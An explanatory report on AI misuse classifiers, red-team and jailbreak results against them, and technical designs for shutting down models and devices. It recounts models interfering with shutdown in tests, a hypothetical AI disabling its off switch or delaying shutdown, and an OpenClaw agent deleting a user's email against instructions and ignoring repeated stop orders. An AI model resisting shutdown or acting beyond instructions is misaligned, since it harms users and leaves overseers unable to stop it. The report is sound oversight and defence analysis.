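Anthropic ran the final system in a shadow deployment, alongside the live service, on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what reached it. The flag rate does not show how many flags were correct. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every one, four flags in five would still be false.

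In the next table, a serious breach is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Running cost (old pair = 100) | Serious breaches | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
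| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly uses less compute. The gain in robustness is less certain, because it is inferred from a single breach. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four breaches on average, but there would still be about a one in nine chance of seeing one or none. The questions and the bounties also changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 study, but their own version of the old pair refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new design.

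Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants also found none for the cascade without a probe, but expert attackers outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort. These results fit Anderson's remark about tiger teams that a failed break-in leaves a system's security unknown.

OpenAI also uses two tiers to monitor for biological misuse. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast first model decides only whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a classifier that uses more compute checks it. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted jailbreaks instead. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an intention, and a biology question can't get past a topic check by sounding innocent. But a topic check also sends harmless questions, such as students' biology homework,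 to the second tier, and it can miss a request disguised as being about something else. Cunningham and colleagues give no miss rate for OpenAI's system, so only the designs can be compared.

### Fable 5 and the switch to a weaker model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to a small group of vetted partners. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same model behind a set of classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on the most advanced AI models, and attempts at distillation (using one model's output to train another). The cybersecurity monitor is a cascade of the kind just described, in which a probe checks all traffic and a language model reads whatever the probe flags.

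After a veto in Claude's apps, the request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice identifying which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a block and a reason by default, but can set up a fallback.

By autumn 2026 the rules had become more detailed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers run on every request and check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a switch to a weaker model. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back, and it may switch again if the text that triggered it is still there. Users can turn off automatic switching, but the classifiers can still block a request, which then pauses the conversation.

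At launch, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would activate in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. SecurityWeek cited early usage data showing that at least 95% of sessions had no fallback. The 5% figure counts correct vetoes as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false positive rate, though it is sometimes taken for one. It is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm, and probably a close one if real misuse is rare. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, a 5% trigger rate would interrupt 50,000 sessions per million, of which at most 100 would be harmful.

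*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that Anthropic blocks even though it knows they are probably benign. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, because the alternative was to hold the model back until the classifiers improved.

Refusal rates, the usual measure of over-caution, do not show how much worse an answer is when it comes from a fallback instead of Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests on benign but sensitive questions, Fable 5 refused 0.01% without the app's standing instructions and 0.49% with them. A fallback answer presumably does not count as a refusal in those tests, however poor it is.

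### How far attackers got

The cybersecurity classifiers did well in Anthropic's own tests. On ExploitBench, a set of tasks that openly ask a model to attack flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, they flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often been working for some time by then. A harder test used an automated attacker, built on an older Claude model, that could break a task into smaller pieces and go back whenever it was blocked. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

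Anthropic also gave access to outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions. Their findings are in the system card.

| Tester | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A jailbreak for single questions within hours; some multi-step attacks about two days later; no reliable way to complete long tasks by release |
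| Gray Swan, public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts; two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Gray Swan, private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One method that exploited a Firefox flaw, after five days adapting it; none universal |
| 10a Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No success on a ransomware task in about 20 hours |
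| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Uneven blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | No compliance with harmful single requests, using 30 public jailbreaks |

The testers in the first and last rows used different methods. The government team developed its own jailbreaks and broke through on single questions within hours, while the unnamed partner used jailbreaks that were already public and never did. The classifiers seem to hold up well against public jailbreaks and less well against skilled people who invent new ones. The institute cautioned that its results were interim and that the hours it needed did not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

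At the launch of Fable 5, ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. But in the system card, roughly that many hours come from a public contest in which entrants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. Anthropic lists this limit, and also that entrants could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block.

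All of this outside evidence reached the public through Anthropic. The institute's findings carry the most weight because the card reproduces them in the institute's own words. They are also the least flattering. Anthropic did not publish the share of harmful requests in real traffic that its classifiers let through.

### A safeguard that users could not see

At launch, the safeguard against frontier AI development worked differently from the others. The original system card, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, said that Anthropic had introduced measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness", without notifying the user, on requests such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. The methods, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included rewriting the prompt, steering the model's internal activations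 and making small adjustments to its weights. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The Fortune article *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described this as a silent switch to a less capable model. The original wording suggests that the same model still answers but does worse work than it could, which is harder to notice.

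Researchers objected, and within two days of the launch Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Requests in this category now fall back visibly to an Opus model, and developers get a reason for the refusal. But the restriction remains. Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models, and the company is worried about speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards. It also told Fortune that it did not want Claude to help US adversaries get more out of their own chips. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim is to slow AI's self-improvement, the company with the best model should itself stop using it for frontier work. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic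 to drop the whole category.

Anthropic hid the safeguard to make it harder to probe. When a visible safeguard blocks an attempt, the attacker learns that it failed and can change something and try again. A visible classifier must therefore be robust, which takes time and usually means covering a broader range of requests, with more false positives. If attackers cannot tell when they have triggered a classifier, the company can make it narrower and affect fewer legitimate users. Anthropic said that hiding the safeguard had let it ship quickly with very few false positives.

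But the hidden version deceives users. Someone who pays for the best model gets deliberately weakened work that looks like the model's best, and may build on it or draw conclusions from it. A hidden false alarm could therefore spoil an experiment, while a visible one wastes only a few minutes. Users also cannot complain about a safeguard if they do not know it affected them, so nobody outside the company could have checked the 0.03% estimate or found out how many of those requests were innocent. Once users learn that a product contains such a safeguard, they have reason to suspect it whenever they get a bad answer.

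For a consumer product, the visible veto seems clearly better, partly because a provider has other ways to discourage probing. Anthropic now tries to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards by charging for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. The charge applies to biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest, but not to cybersecurity. The drawback is that an innocent user whose question triggers one of those classifiers pays for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer. A notice can also tell users that a veto occurred without revealing which words caused it.

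### Tighter on code, looser on biology

Anthropic had to retune the cybersecurity classifier almost immediately. Researchers at Amazon reported that they had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The report led to a government order and a suspension of the model that lasted until 1 July. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It classed the bypass as a minor intrusion into the safety margin that gave access to routine defensive work but to none of the abilities the classifiers are meant to restrict.

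Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier before restoring access. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Its 99% figure differs from the one in the illustrative example, which was the share of all harmful sessions that a monitor catches. Anthropic's figure covers only one known technique and does not measure how well the classifier handles variations on it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers consider them "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures from the tests.

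In biology, by contrast, Anthropic relaxed its safeguards. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because helpful and dangerous work can look the same in that field. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. For two months, people who asked about their symptoms or lab results could get answers from a weaker model instead. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks to the weaker model in the company's own testing.

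Questions to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology. Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity cascade, which triggers fallback less often than Fable 5's, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

An 85% fall in fallbacks could mean that the classifier has become better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, or that it lets more of both through. Fable 5 had been blocking nearly everything in biology, so most of the fall probably comes from harmless questions that are no longer blocked. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. The announcement doesn't give the old and new classifiers' miss rates on the same set of harmful requests, which would show how much protection, if any, was lost.

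## How can a shutdown hold against the user or the operator?

A monitor cannot block harm it fails to detect, so someone must also be able to stop the whole system. Whoever operates it often wants to keep it running. A user may want to keep using an assistant after the provider has banned them, and a company may want to keep selling a product built on a faulty model. The model may also interfere with the shutdown.

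### A switch the model cannot reach

A model can follow an instruction to stop, but its response is an output like any other, so whatever has gone wrong with the model can affect that response too. In tests, models have interfered with instructions to shut down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates why this might happen with a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The machine will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so if it is sufficiently intelligent, it has a reason to disable the switch, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

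The switch should therefore act on something the model cannot alter, such as the power supply, the network connection or the process that runs the model. An operating system can end a program whether or not the program responds. But an agent with administrator rights on the computer that holds its off switch can tamper with the switch. A stop button in a chat app is outside the model's control only if pressing it ends the work on the server. If it only adds "please stop" to the conversation, whether the work stops still depends on the model's response.

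### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, responds to Russell's problem that most goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. Designers could instead make shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second, then make the off switch hard to reach. An ordinary AI would do the work because it could not get to the switch, while an AI capable enough to be dangerous would get to it and shut itself down.

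The design places one sandbox, an isolated computing environment, inside another. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and the off switch is between them. Any ability that worries the designers should provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, they could make the inner sandbox open when anyone visits a certain public website. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web, or learned to talk people into visiting pages, could then turn itself off at once.

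Conitzer gives an informal proof that depends on four conditions. Let *c* be any dangerous set of capabilities:

- A lower set, *a*, is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI with capabilities *b*, where *a* < *b* < *c*, before they try anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the switch immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

If all four hold for every *c*, nobody builds a dangerous AI. But each could easily fail. The first requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability, and the second fails if capabilities jump suddenly. The third is doubtful because training shapes a model's behaviour as well as its stated goal. An AI trained to complete every task might delay its shutdown to finish the useful work. It might also shut itself down destructively, or create other AIs to make sure it stays off.

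The fourth condition depends on people, who may respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the switch is out of reach. An AI that fails to escape for years also poses a danger, because society may come to depend on it before it succeeds. Conitzer suggests escape routes that an AI would either find at once or never find, and presents the idea as an addition to other safety methods. The idea would do little about most misuse of consumer software, because a model can help a fraudster without being capable enough to reach the switch.

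### Stopping a hosted model by degrees

When the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can stop or limit it without touching anyone's device. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposed plan for how AI developers should respond to incidents, lists restrictions that range from capping prompts to destroying the model. The next table combines some of these with two steps from ordinary computer security, revoking credentials and destroying keys.

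| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle requests | Heavy use, such as automated campaigns | Every capability, at a slower pace |
| Disable one capability, such as web browsing | New uses of that capability | The rest of the model, and anything an agent has already set in motion |
| Suspend an account | One customer's access | Every other account, including a new one that the same person opens |
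| Revoke credentials | An agent's access to email, shops or other services | The model, and any session that a service doesn't check again |
| Stop inference (running the model to produce answers) | All new output from the model | Stored copies of the model, and programs that an agent started elsewhere |
| Destroy keys | Any later use of the encrypted model files | Copies that a server has already decrypted, and copies under other keys |

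Throttling affects agents more than people, because an agent may send hundreds of requests for one task. It would do little to stop a person who needs only one dangerous answer. *Deployment Corrections* describes a scenario in which a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, making a new type of agent practical. Journalists discover that people are using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, that it had listed in advance.

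Suspending an account can also leave an agent's unfinished work running. To use someone's email, an agent typically holds a token, a string of characters that the email company accepts in place of a password. If the agent has put the token in a script on another server, the script can keep sending messages after the AI provider suspends the account. Stopping it requires the email company to cancel the token or someone to shut down that server.

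Stopping inference cuts off everyone, including those who did nothing wrong. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built products on them. *Deployment Corrections* warns that companies may hesitate to shut down a model once customers depend on it, and that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cost lives. This is a reason to prepare milder steps and a replacement model in advance, since a company whose only option is a full shutdown may wait too long to act.

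Destroying keys works only if the provider stores the model's weights encrypted. Once every copy of the key is gone, the files are useless. But a server that has already loaded the model doesn't need the key again, so the provider also has to stop inference. It can also give new servers the key only if they pass remote attestation. None of these steps affects open-weight copies on other people's computers.

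A provider can lock data without destroying it. Vault, a HashiCorp program that companies use to store passwords and keys, has a "seal" command that discards the main key from the computer's memory. The data stays locked until people supply what is needed to recover the key. If the alarm turns out to be false, locking the data is much safer than destroying it.

### Stopping a device in someone else's hands

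A provider can disable features on a customer's laptop by sending a signed configuration, a file that lists which features may run. Secure boot keeps the user from replacing the software that reads the file, and the signature keeps them from forging the file itself.

A user can still undo a shutdown by restoring an old configuration file. Suppose version 7 of the configuration allows the assistant to run and version 8 turns it off. Both have valid signatures, so a user who restores version 7 from a backup gets the assistant back. To prevent this, the device needs a counter that can only go up, such as one built from fuses in the chip that can't be restored once blown. When the device installs version 8, it sets the counter to 8 and from then on rejects anything older. The same method keeps people from reinstalling an old operating system with a known flaw.

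Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, applied this method to the firmware of data-centre chips. The counter blocks only versions below its current value. If the manufacturer signs a faulty release, any chip whose counter has not moved past that release can run it indefinitely. A chip may also have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If it had 100 and used one a day, it would run out in just over three months.

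A user can defeat both the signature and the counter by keeping configuration 8 from reaching the device. The device therefore has to stop on its own when it stops receiving messages. Engineers already use watchdog timers to recover from crashes. A watchdog timer is a hardware countdown that restarts or stops a machine unless software resets it in time. But a program can misbehave and still reset the timer on schedule. The timer works better as a shutdown mechanism if resetting it requires a message signed by someone outside the device.

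*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of such countdowns into each AI chip. Each is a small circuit with an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. A valid licence raises the allowance and each operation lowers it. At zero, the circuit stops doing some small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. The circuit also generates a new random number for each licence request, and the licence must match it, so nobody can reuse an old one.

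Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up roughly 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip with 80 billion transistors. To defeat this design, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the computing logic beside them, whereas a single successful attack is normally enough.

### A lease that runs out

A lease is a signed licence to run that expires unless someone renews it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that a lease is the only reliable way to build a remote off switch. The owner controls which messages reach the device and can block a signal to stop, but if the owner blocks a renewal, the device stops when the lease expires.

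Suppose an assistant on a laptop has a 24-hour lease and renews it every 6 hours. If the provider revokes the device, the next renewal fails, and the assistant stops within 24 hours of its last successful renewal. If the provider's server breaks down instead, every device that is due for renewal still has 18 hours left. Provided that devices keep trying to renew, an outage of less than 18 hours stops no honest device. For a lease of length *L* and a renewal interval *R*:

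longest run after the last renewal = *L*

longest outage that every connected device survives = *L* − *R*

| Lease | Renewal | A revoked device stops within | Safe outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Every day | 30 days | Under 29 days |
| 24 hours | Every 6 hours | 24 hours | Under 18 hours |
| 6 hours | Every hour | 6 hours | Under 5 hours |
| 1 hour | Every 15 minutes | 1 hour | Under 45 minutes |

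A shorter lease stops a dangerous device sooner, but it also means that a shorter outage can stop everyone else's devices. Renewing more often helps devices survive slightly longer outages, but *L* − *R* can never exceed *L*. A provider that wants its customers to get through a two-day outage must therefore let a revoked device run for more than two days. Renewing more often also increases the load on the server. Ten million devices make about 460 requests a second if they renew every 6 hours, and about 11,000 if they renew every 15 minutes.

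Leases create new ways to do harm. Someone who keeps the provider's server offline for 18 hours would start to shut down legitimate devices, and by 24 hours all of them would have stopped. To survive a broken connection, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Those backups could work for a data centre but not for millions of laptop owners. A customer who spends a week without internet access would also lose the assistant, even if the model runs entirely on their laptop.

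The device also needs a clock, or some other measure of time, that its owner cannot change. If a lease expires at noon on Tuesday, an owner who sets the clock back to Monday every evening will never reach the deadline. Signed time messages from the provider do not solve this, because the owner can block them. If the device uses a clock, it must keep running while the power is off.

One alternative is to count the chip's clock cycles, the steps by which a processor works. Petrie's sample licence from 2024 allows 10^15 cycles, which is about eight days of use at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that because this measures use rather than time, an operator could secretly leave a chip idle and save its allowance for later. An operator could also collect several licences in advance and keep using them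 after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie's 2024 design would require proof that the chip had used up its old licences before it could get a new one. For a consumer device, a fixed expiry time and a protected clock are simpler.

### Three keyholders out of five

Whoever holds the key that signs the leases has power over every device. A thief with the key could issue unlimited leases, and if every copy of the key were lost, no device could renew its lease. An honest keyholder might also be asleep when someone needs to order a shutdown. Quorum control addresses these problems by dividing authority among several people and requiring a minimum number of them to agree.

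Suppose any three of five keyholders can order a shutdown, and each is reachable 90% of the time. If their absences are independent, the chance of reaching at least three is:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

If any three of five keyholders can order a shutdown, and each is independently available 90% of the time, a shutdown is possible 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a single keyholder and 59% if all five must agree. Requiring three keys also protects against abuse. If an attacker had a 5% chance of gaining control of each key, again independently, the chance of controlling three or more would be about 0.1%.

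Independence is a strong assumption, because five employees of one company may share an office, an email system and a boss. If a shared failure made all of them unreachable 5% of the time, a shutdown would be possible at most 95% of the time, however many keyholders the company added. Keyholders from different organisations and time zones are a better choice.

There are two common ways to enforce the rule. HashiCorp's Vault uses Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits one key into shares. For a threshold of three, the secret *s* is the constant term of a curve:

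f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x²

The numbers a₁ and a₂ are random, and each keyholder receives one point on the curve. Any three keyholders can combine their points to work out the curve and therefore *s*. Two keyholders learn nothing about *s* if the arithmetic is done over a finite set of numbers, because their points are consistent with every possible value of it. According to KodeKloud's *Unsealing with Key Shards*, Vault creates five shares by default and requires three.

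Alternatively, each keyholder can have a separate signing key, and the device can count valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for software updates that ignores unknown signers, counts each known signer once and accepts the update when the count reaches the required number. Separate keys seem a better choice for shutdown orders, because the full key never exists in one place and the signatures show who approved the order.

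Restarting a system may require more keyholders than stopping it. In Vault, one operator with full privileges can seal the data, but reopening it requires the key shares. HashiCorp explains that this lets a company lock its data quickly when it detects an intruder. The argument for copying this in AI software is that delaying a stop can be dangerous, while a mistaken stop can usually be reversed. The company also loses money every hour the system is off, which gives it a reason to restart too soon. *Deployment Corrections* includes the option of a moratorium, under which the model stays off until an independent review approves its return.

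The argument against letting one person stop a service for millions of people is that this person becomes a target for bribes and threats. A stricter rule for restarting also makes mistaken shutdowns last longer. If four of the five keyholders had to agree, they would be able to restart the service only 92% of the time. For consumer software, a sensible compromise would let one or two keyholders order a stop that lapses after a day or two unless three confirm it. Restarting after a confirmed shutdown would require at least one keyholder from outside the company.

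If devices run on leases and *k* of *n* keyholders must sign each renewal, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the devices by refusing to sign. That means three people under a 3-of-5 rule and two under a 4-of-5 rule. The devices also stop if that many keyholders cannot be reached, so in practice the keyholders' computers would have to sign routine renewals automatically.

### A lock against the machine's operator

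A data-centre operator is harder to restrain than a laptop owner because it may have thousands of chips and a team of hardware engineers. Someone with physical access to a chip can sometimes make a secure boot check pass when it should fail. The strongest proposed safeguard against such an operator is probably the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues described in 2025. It is a proposal for AI chips, not a consumer product.

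A flexHEG device would put an AI chip and a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can check the AI chip's work and block anything that breaks the rules. If sensors detect someone trying to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It can also blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, which permanently ruins the chip. The sensors and fuses would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely.

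A tamper-evident seal would not be enough to enforce a shutdown, because an operator who no longer fears being caught could break it and keep using the chips. The tamper response removes the benefit of breaking in by making the chip unusable once someone opens the enclosure.

The rules can change after installation, but only if enough of the designated parties sign the update. Petrie and Aarne would require more signatures for major changes than for minor ones. They would also require the chips to have licences that expire, each specifying the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. If licences lasted three months, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Licences can arrive by any channel, so the chips need no internet connection.

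The closest existing products are small security processors, such as those that protect cryptographic keys. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard for physical protection. Nobody had publicly broken them, although someone had broken an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce much more heat. An enclosure with active sensors also needs a battery to offer any protection when the power is off.

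*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses deriving the chip's key from measurements of the enclosure, which avoids the need for a battery. Damage to the enclosure changes the measurements, and the key is lost. But deriving the key can take seconds, and Petrie and Aarne note that some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

Estimates of how long this would take vary with the design. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements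 on AI*, were more cautious about such technologies in general, noting that many did not yet exist or had not undergone demanding tests.

Even if a lock were perfect, whoever controlled it could misuse it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of this sort would have significant potential for abuse, and suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. They also describe a "baseline ruleset", a limited set of computations that a chip could still run if its licence expired. This would protect owners from losing all use of their chips to a hostile authority. But if the baseline contained a security flaw, nobody could force owners to install a fix.

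The guarantee processor also has no access to what people do with a result. A search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the person running it plans to repair them or exploit them. The enclosure would also be a poor fit for a phone or laptop, because a repair shop has to open the case to replace a battery.

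## How can a user's off switch hold against the developer?

A user's off switch has to work even when the company that wrote it tries to override it. Signatures and secure boot keep a banned user from restarting an assistant, but they don't stop the developer, who can sign an update that turns on a feature the owner has turned off.

### When an update turns the feature back on

In early 2025, software updates turned Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, back on for some people who had opted out. The features had become opt-out with iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3, so compatible devices turned them on automatically. According to heise online's *iOS 18.3.1 and macOS 15.3.1*, the German publisher's editors had switched the features off by hand and found them active after the next updates. The devices also downloaded the language models again. MacRumors' *Apple's Latest Updates Re-Enable Apple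 Intelligence on Some Devices* (2025) put the storage needed at up to 7 GB.

Not every device behaved this way. One user quoted by 9to5Mac found the features turned back on on a MacBook Pro but not on a Mac mini, and only the MacBook had shown a setup screen after the update. The screen had a "Continue" button but no way to decline. A month later, MacRumors' *PSA* (2025) reported the same behaviour and the same button in iOS 18.3.2.

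Apple does not appear to have explained publicly whether it intended this. A setup program that turns the setting on whenever someone taps "Continue" would produce the same result whether that was deliberate or a mistake. Owners who noticed had to find the setting and turn it off again after each such update.

### One toggle for features that don't exist yet

Mozilla says that users' choices about AI features in its Firefox browser stay in place across updates. Firefox 148, released on 24 February 2026, has a toggle called "Block AI enhancements" that turns off AI features and the pop-ups that promote them. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists five features that users can also control individually: translation, image descriptions in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews and a chatbot in the sidebar.

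The toggle also blocks generative AI features that Mozilla hasn't released yet. An ordinary setting covers one existing feature, so a user who has turned off five features may find a sixth running after the next update. But Mozilla decides what counts as a generative AI feature, and the toggle doesn't stop a website from offering its own chatbot.

TechSpot's *Firefox 148 rolls out promised AI kill switch* reports that Mozilla added the control after users objected to its new chief executive's plans for AI in the browser. It also says that all the AI features are off by default, but Mozilla's announcement says only that they are optional and easy to turn on or off. The toggle is therefore the safer choice for someone who wants none of them.

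Nothing technical prevents Mozilla from breaking its promise in a later version, but Firefox's source code is public, so outsiders could find a change that made the browser ignore the toggle. That makes the control tamper-evident against Mozilla, provided that someone checks the code and that the browser people download matches it.

### What the developer would have to do

Suppose a note-taking app has an AI assistant that summarises notes, partly with a small model on the laptop and partly on the company's server. The next table ranks six ways to turn the assistant off, starting with the easiest for the developer to defeat.

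| Switch | What the developer would have to do | What the switch does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Setting in the app | Change it in an update, or add a feature that it doesn't cover | Anything the developer leaves out of it |
| Browser-wide or system-wide setting | Ignore it, or persuade the browser or system maker to change it | AI in apps and websites that don't consult it |
| Deleting the model files | Download them again | Summaries made on the server |
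| Operating-system permission | Get the user to grant it, or find a route that it doesn't cover | Use of data that the app already holds |
| Network block | Move the AI traffic to an address that the app needs for other work | The model on the laptop |
| Physical switch | Change the hardware, or get someone to flip the switch | Anything that doesn't depend on the part it disconnects |

This ranking assumes that different companies make the app and the operating system. If the same company makes both, as with Apple Intelligence, it can change a system-wide setting or a permission as easily as a setting in the app.

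Deleting the model files ranks low because the Apple updates downloaded them again. A permission is better, since the operating system checks it each time the app requests the microphone or a folder of documents, and updating the app does not change the user's choice. But few permissions apply specifically to AI, so an app that needs access to notes to display them can also pass them to a model.

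A user can set up a network block on the home router or in a firewall, a program that controls which connections a computer may make. The block can refuse connections to the company's AI server and allow those to the server that backs up the notes. If the developer moves both services to one address, encryption hides which of them the app is using, and the user has to give up the backups to keep the assistant off. A block on the router also stops working when the laptop joins another network.

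A physical switch is the hardest to defeat because software cannot override it, but it is the least selective. Apple's microphone disconnect stops an assistant from listening while the laptop's lid is closed, but not from reading what the owner types. Turning off the laptop stops everything running on it, but not an agent running in a data centre.

A developer can also undermine an off switch without changing it. Performance with the AI off depends heavily on the product's other components, which CSIRO notes as a drawback of its AI mode switcher. If the company lets its ordinary search get worse, users who turned the AI off may turn it back on just to find their notes.

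Users could refuse all updates, but they would then miss security fixes, which would usually leave them worse off. Developers could avoid this by releasing security fixes separately from new features. Failing that, an update could read the user's existing choices before applying any defaults, and treat a missing choice as "off".

### The agent that kept deleting email

Users can usually take their time finding the menu that turns off a feature, but an agent may do damage while they look. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to wait for her approval before acting.

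In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the instruction had worked well on a "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the record of a long session to make room for more. Compaction dropped her instruction, and the agent began deleting email.

Yue's timestamped screenshots show that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals, but it kept issuing commands to delete old email. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. In a later message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she said it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*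 (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, though an AI system wrote that summary.

Compaction explains why the agent lost the original instruction but not why it ignored three new ones. Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in its files. She told another user that she might have missed something and had not yet worked that part out, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

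Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reported a possible explanation from readers, who said that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message consisting only of the word "stop". If they are right, the software itself acts on that message but passes "Stop don't do anything" to the model as ordinary text. Few people would think to shorten the message while watching their email disappear.

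The agent apologised, promised that it would not happen again, and added a rule to its memory file. The file is more useful than the promise because its contents survive compaction, so the rule will still be there in a long session. However, the rule only works if the model follows it.

### Three ways to stop an agent

A typed "stop" works only if the software delivers it in time and the model follows it. Some agents may not read new messages until they finish the current step, and a step can contain a loop that deletes a thousand emails. Software that recognises a stop command before the model receives it avoids both problems, as long as it also interrupts the step. A stop button can do the same, and the user doesn't need to know the right word.

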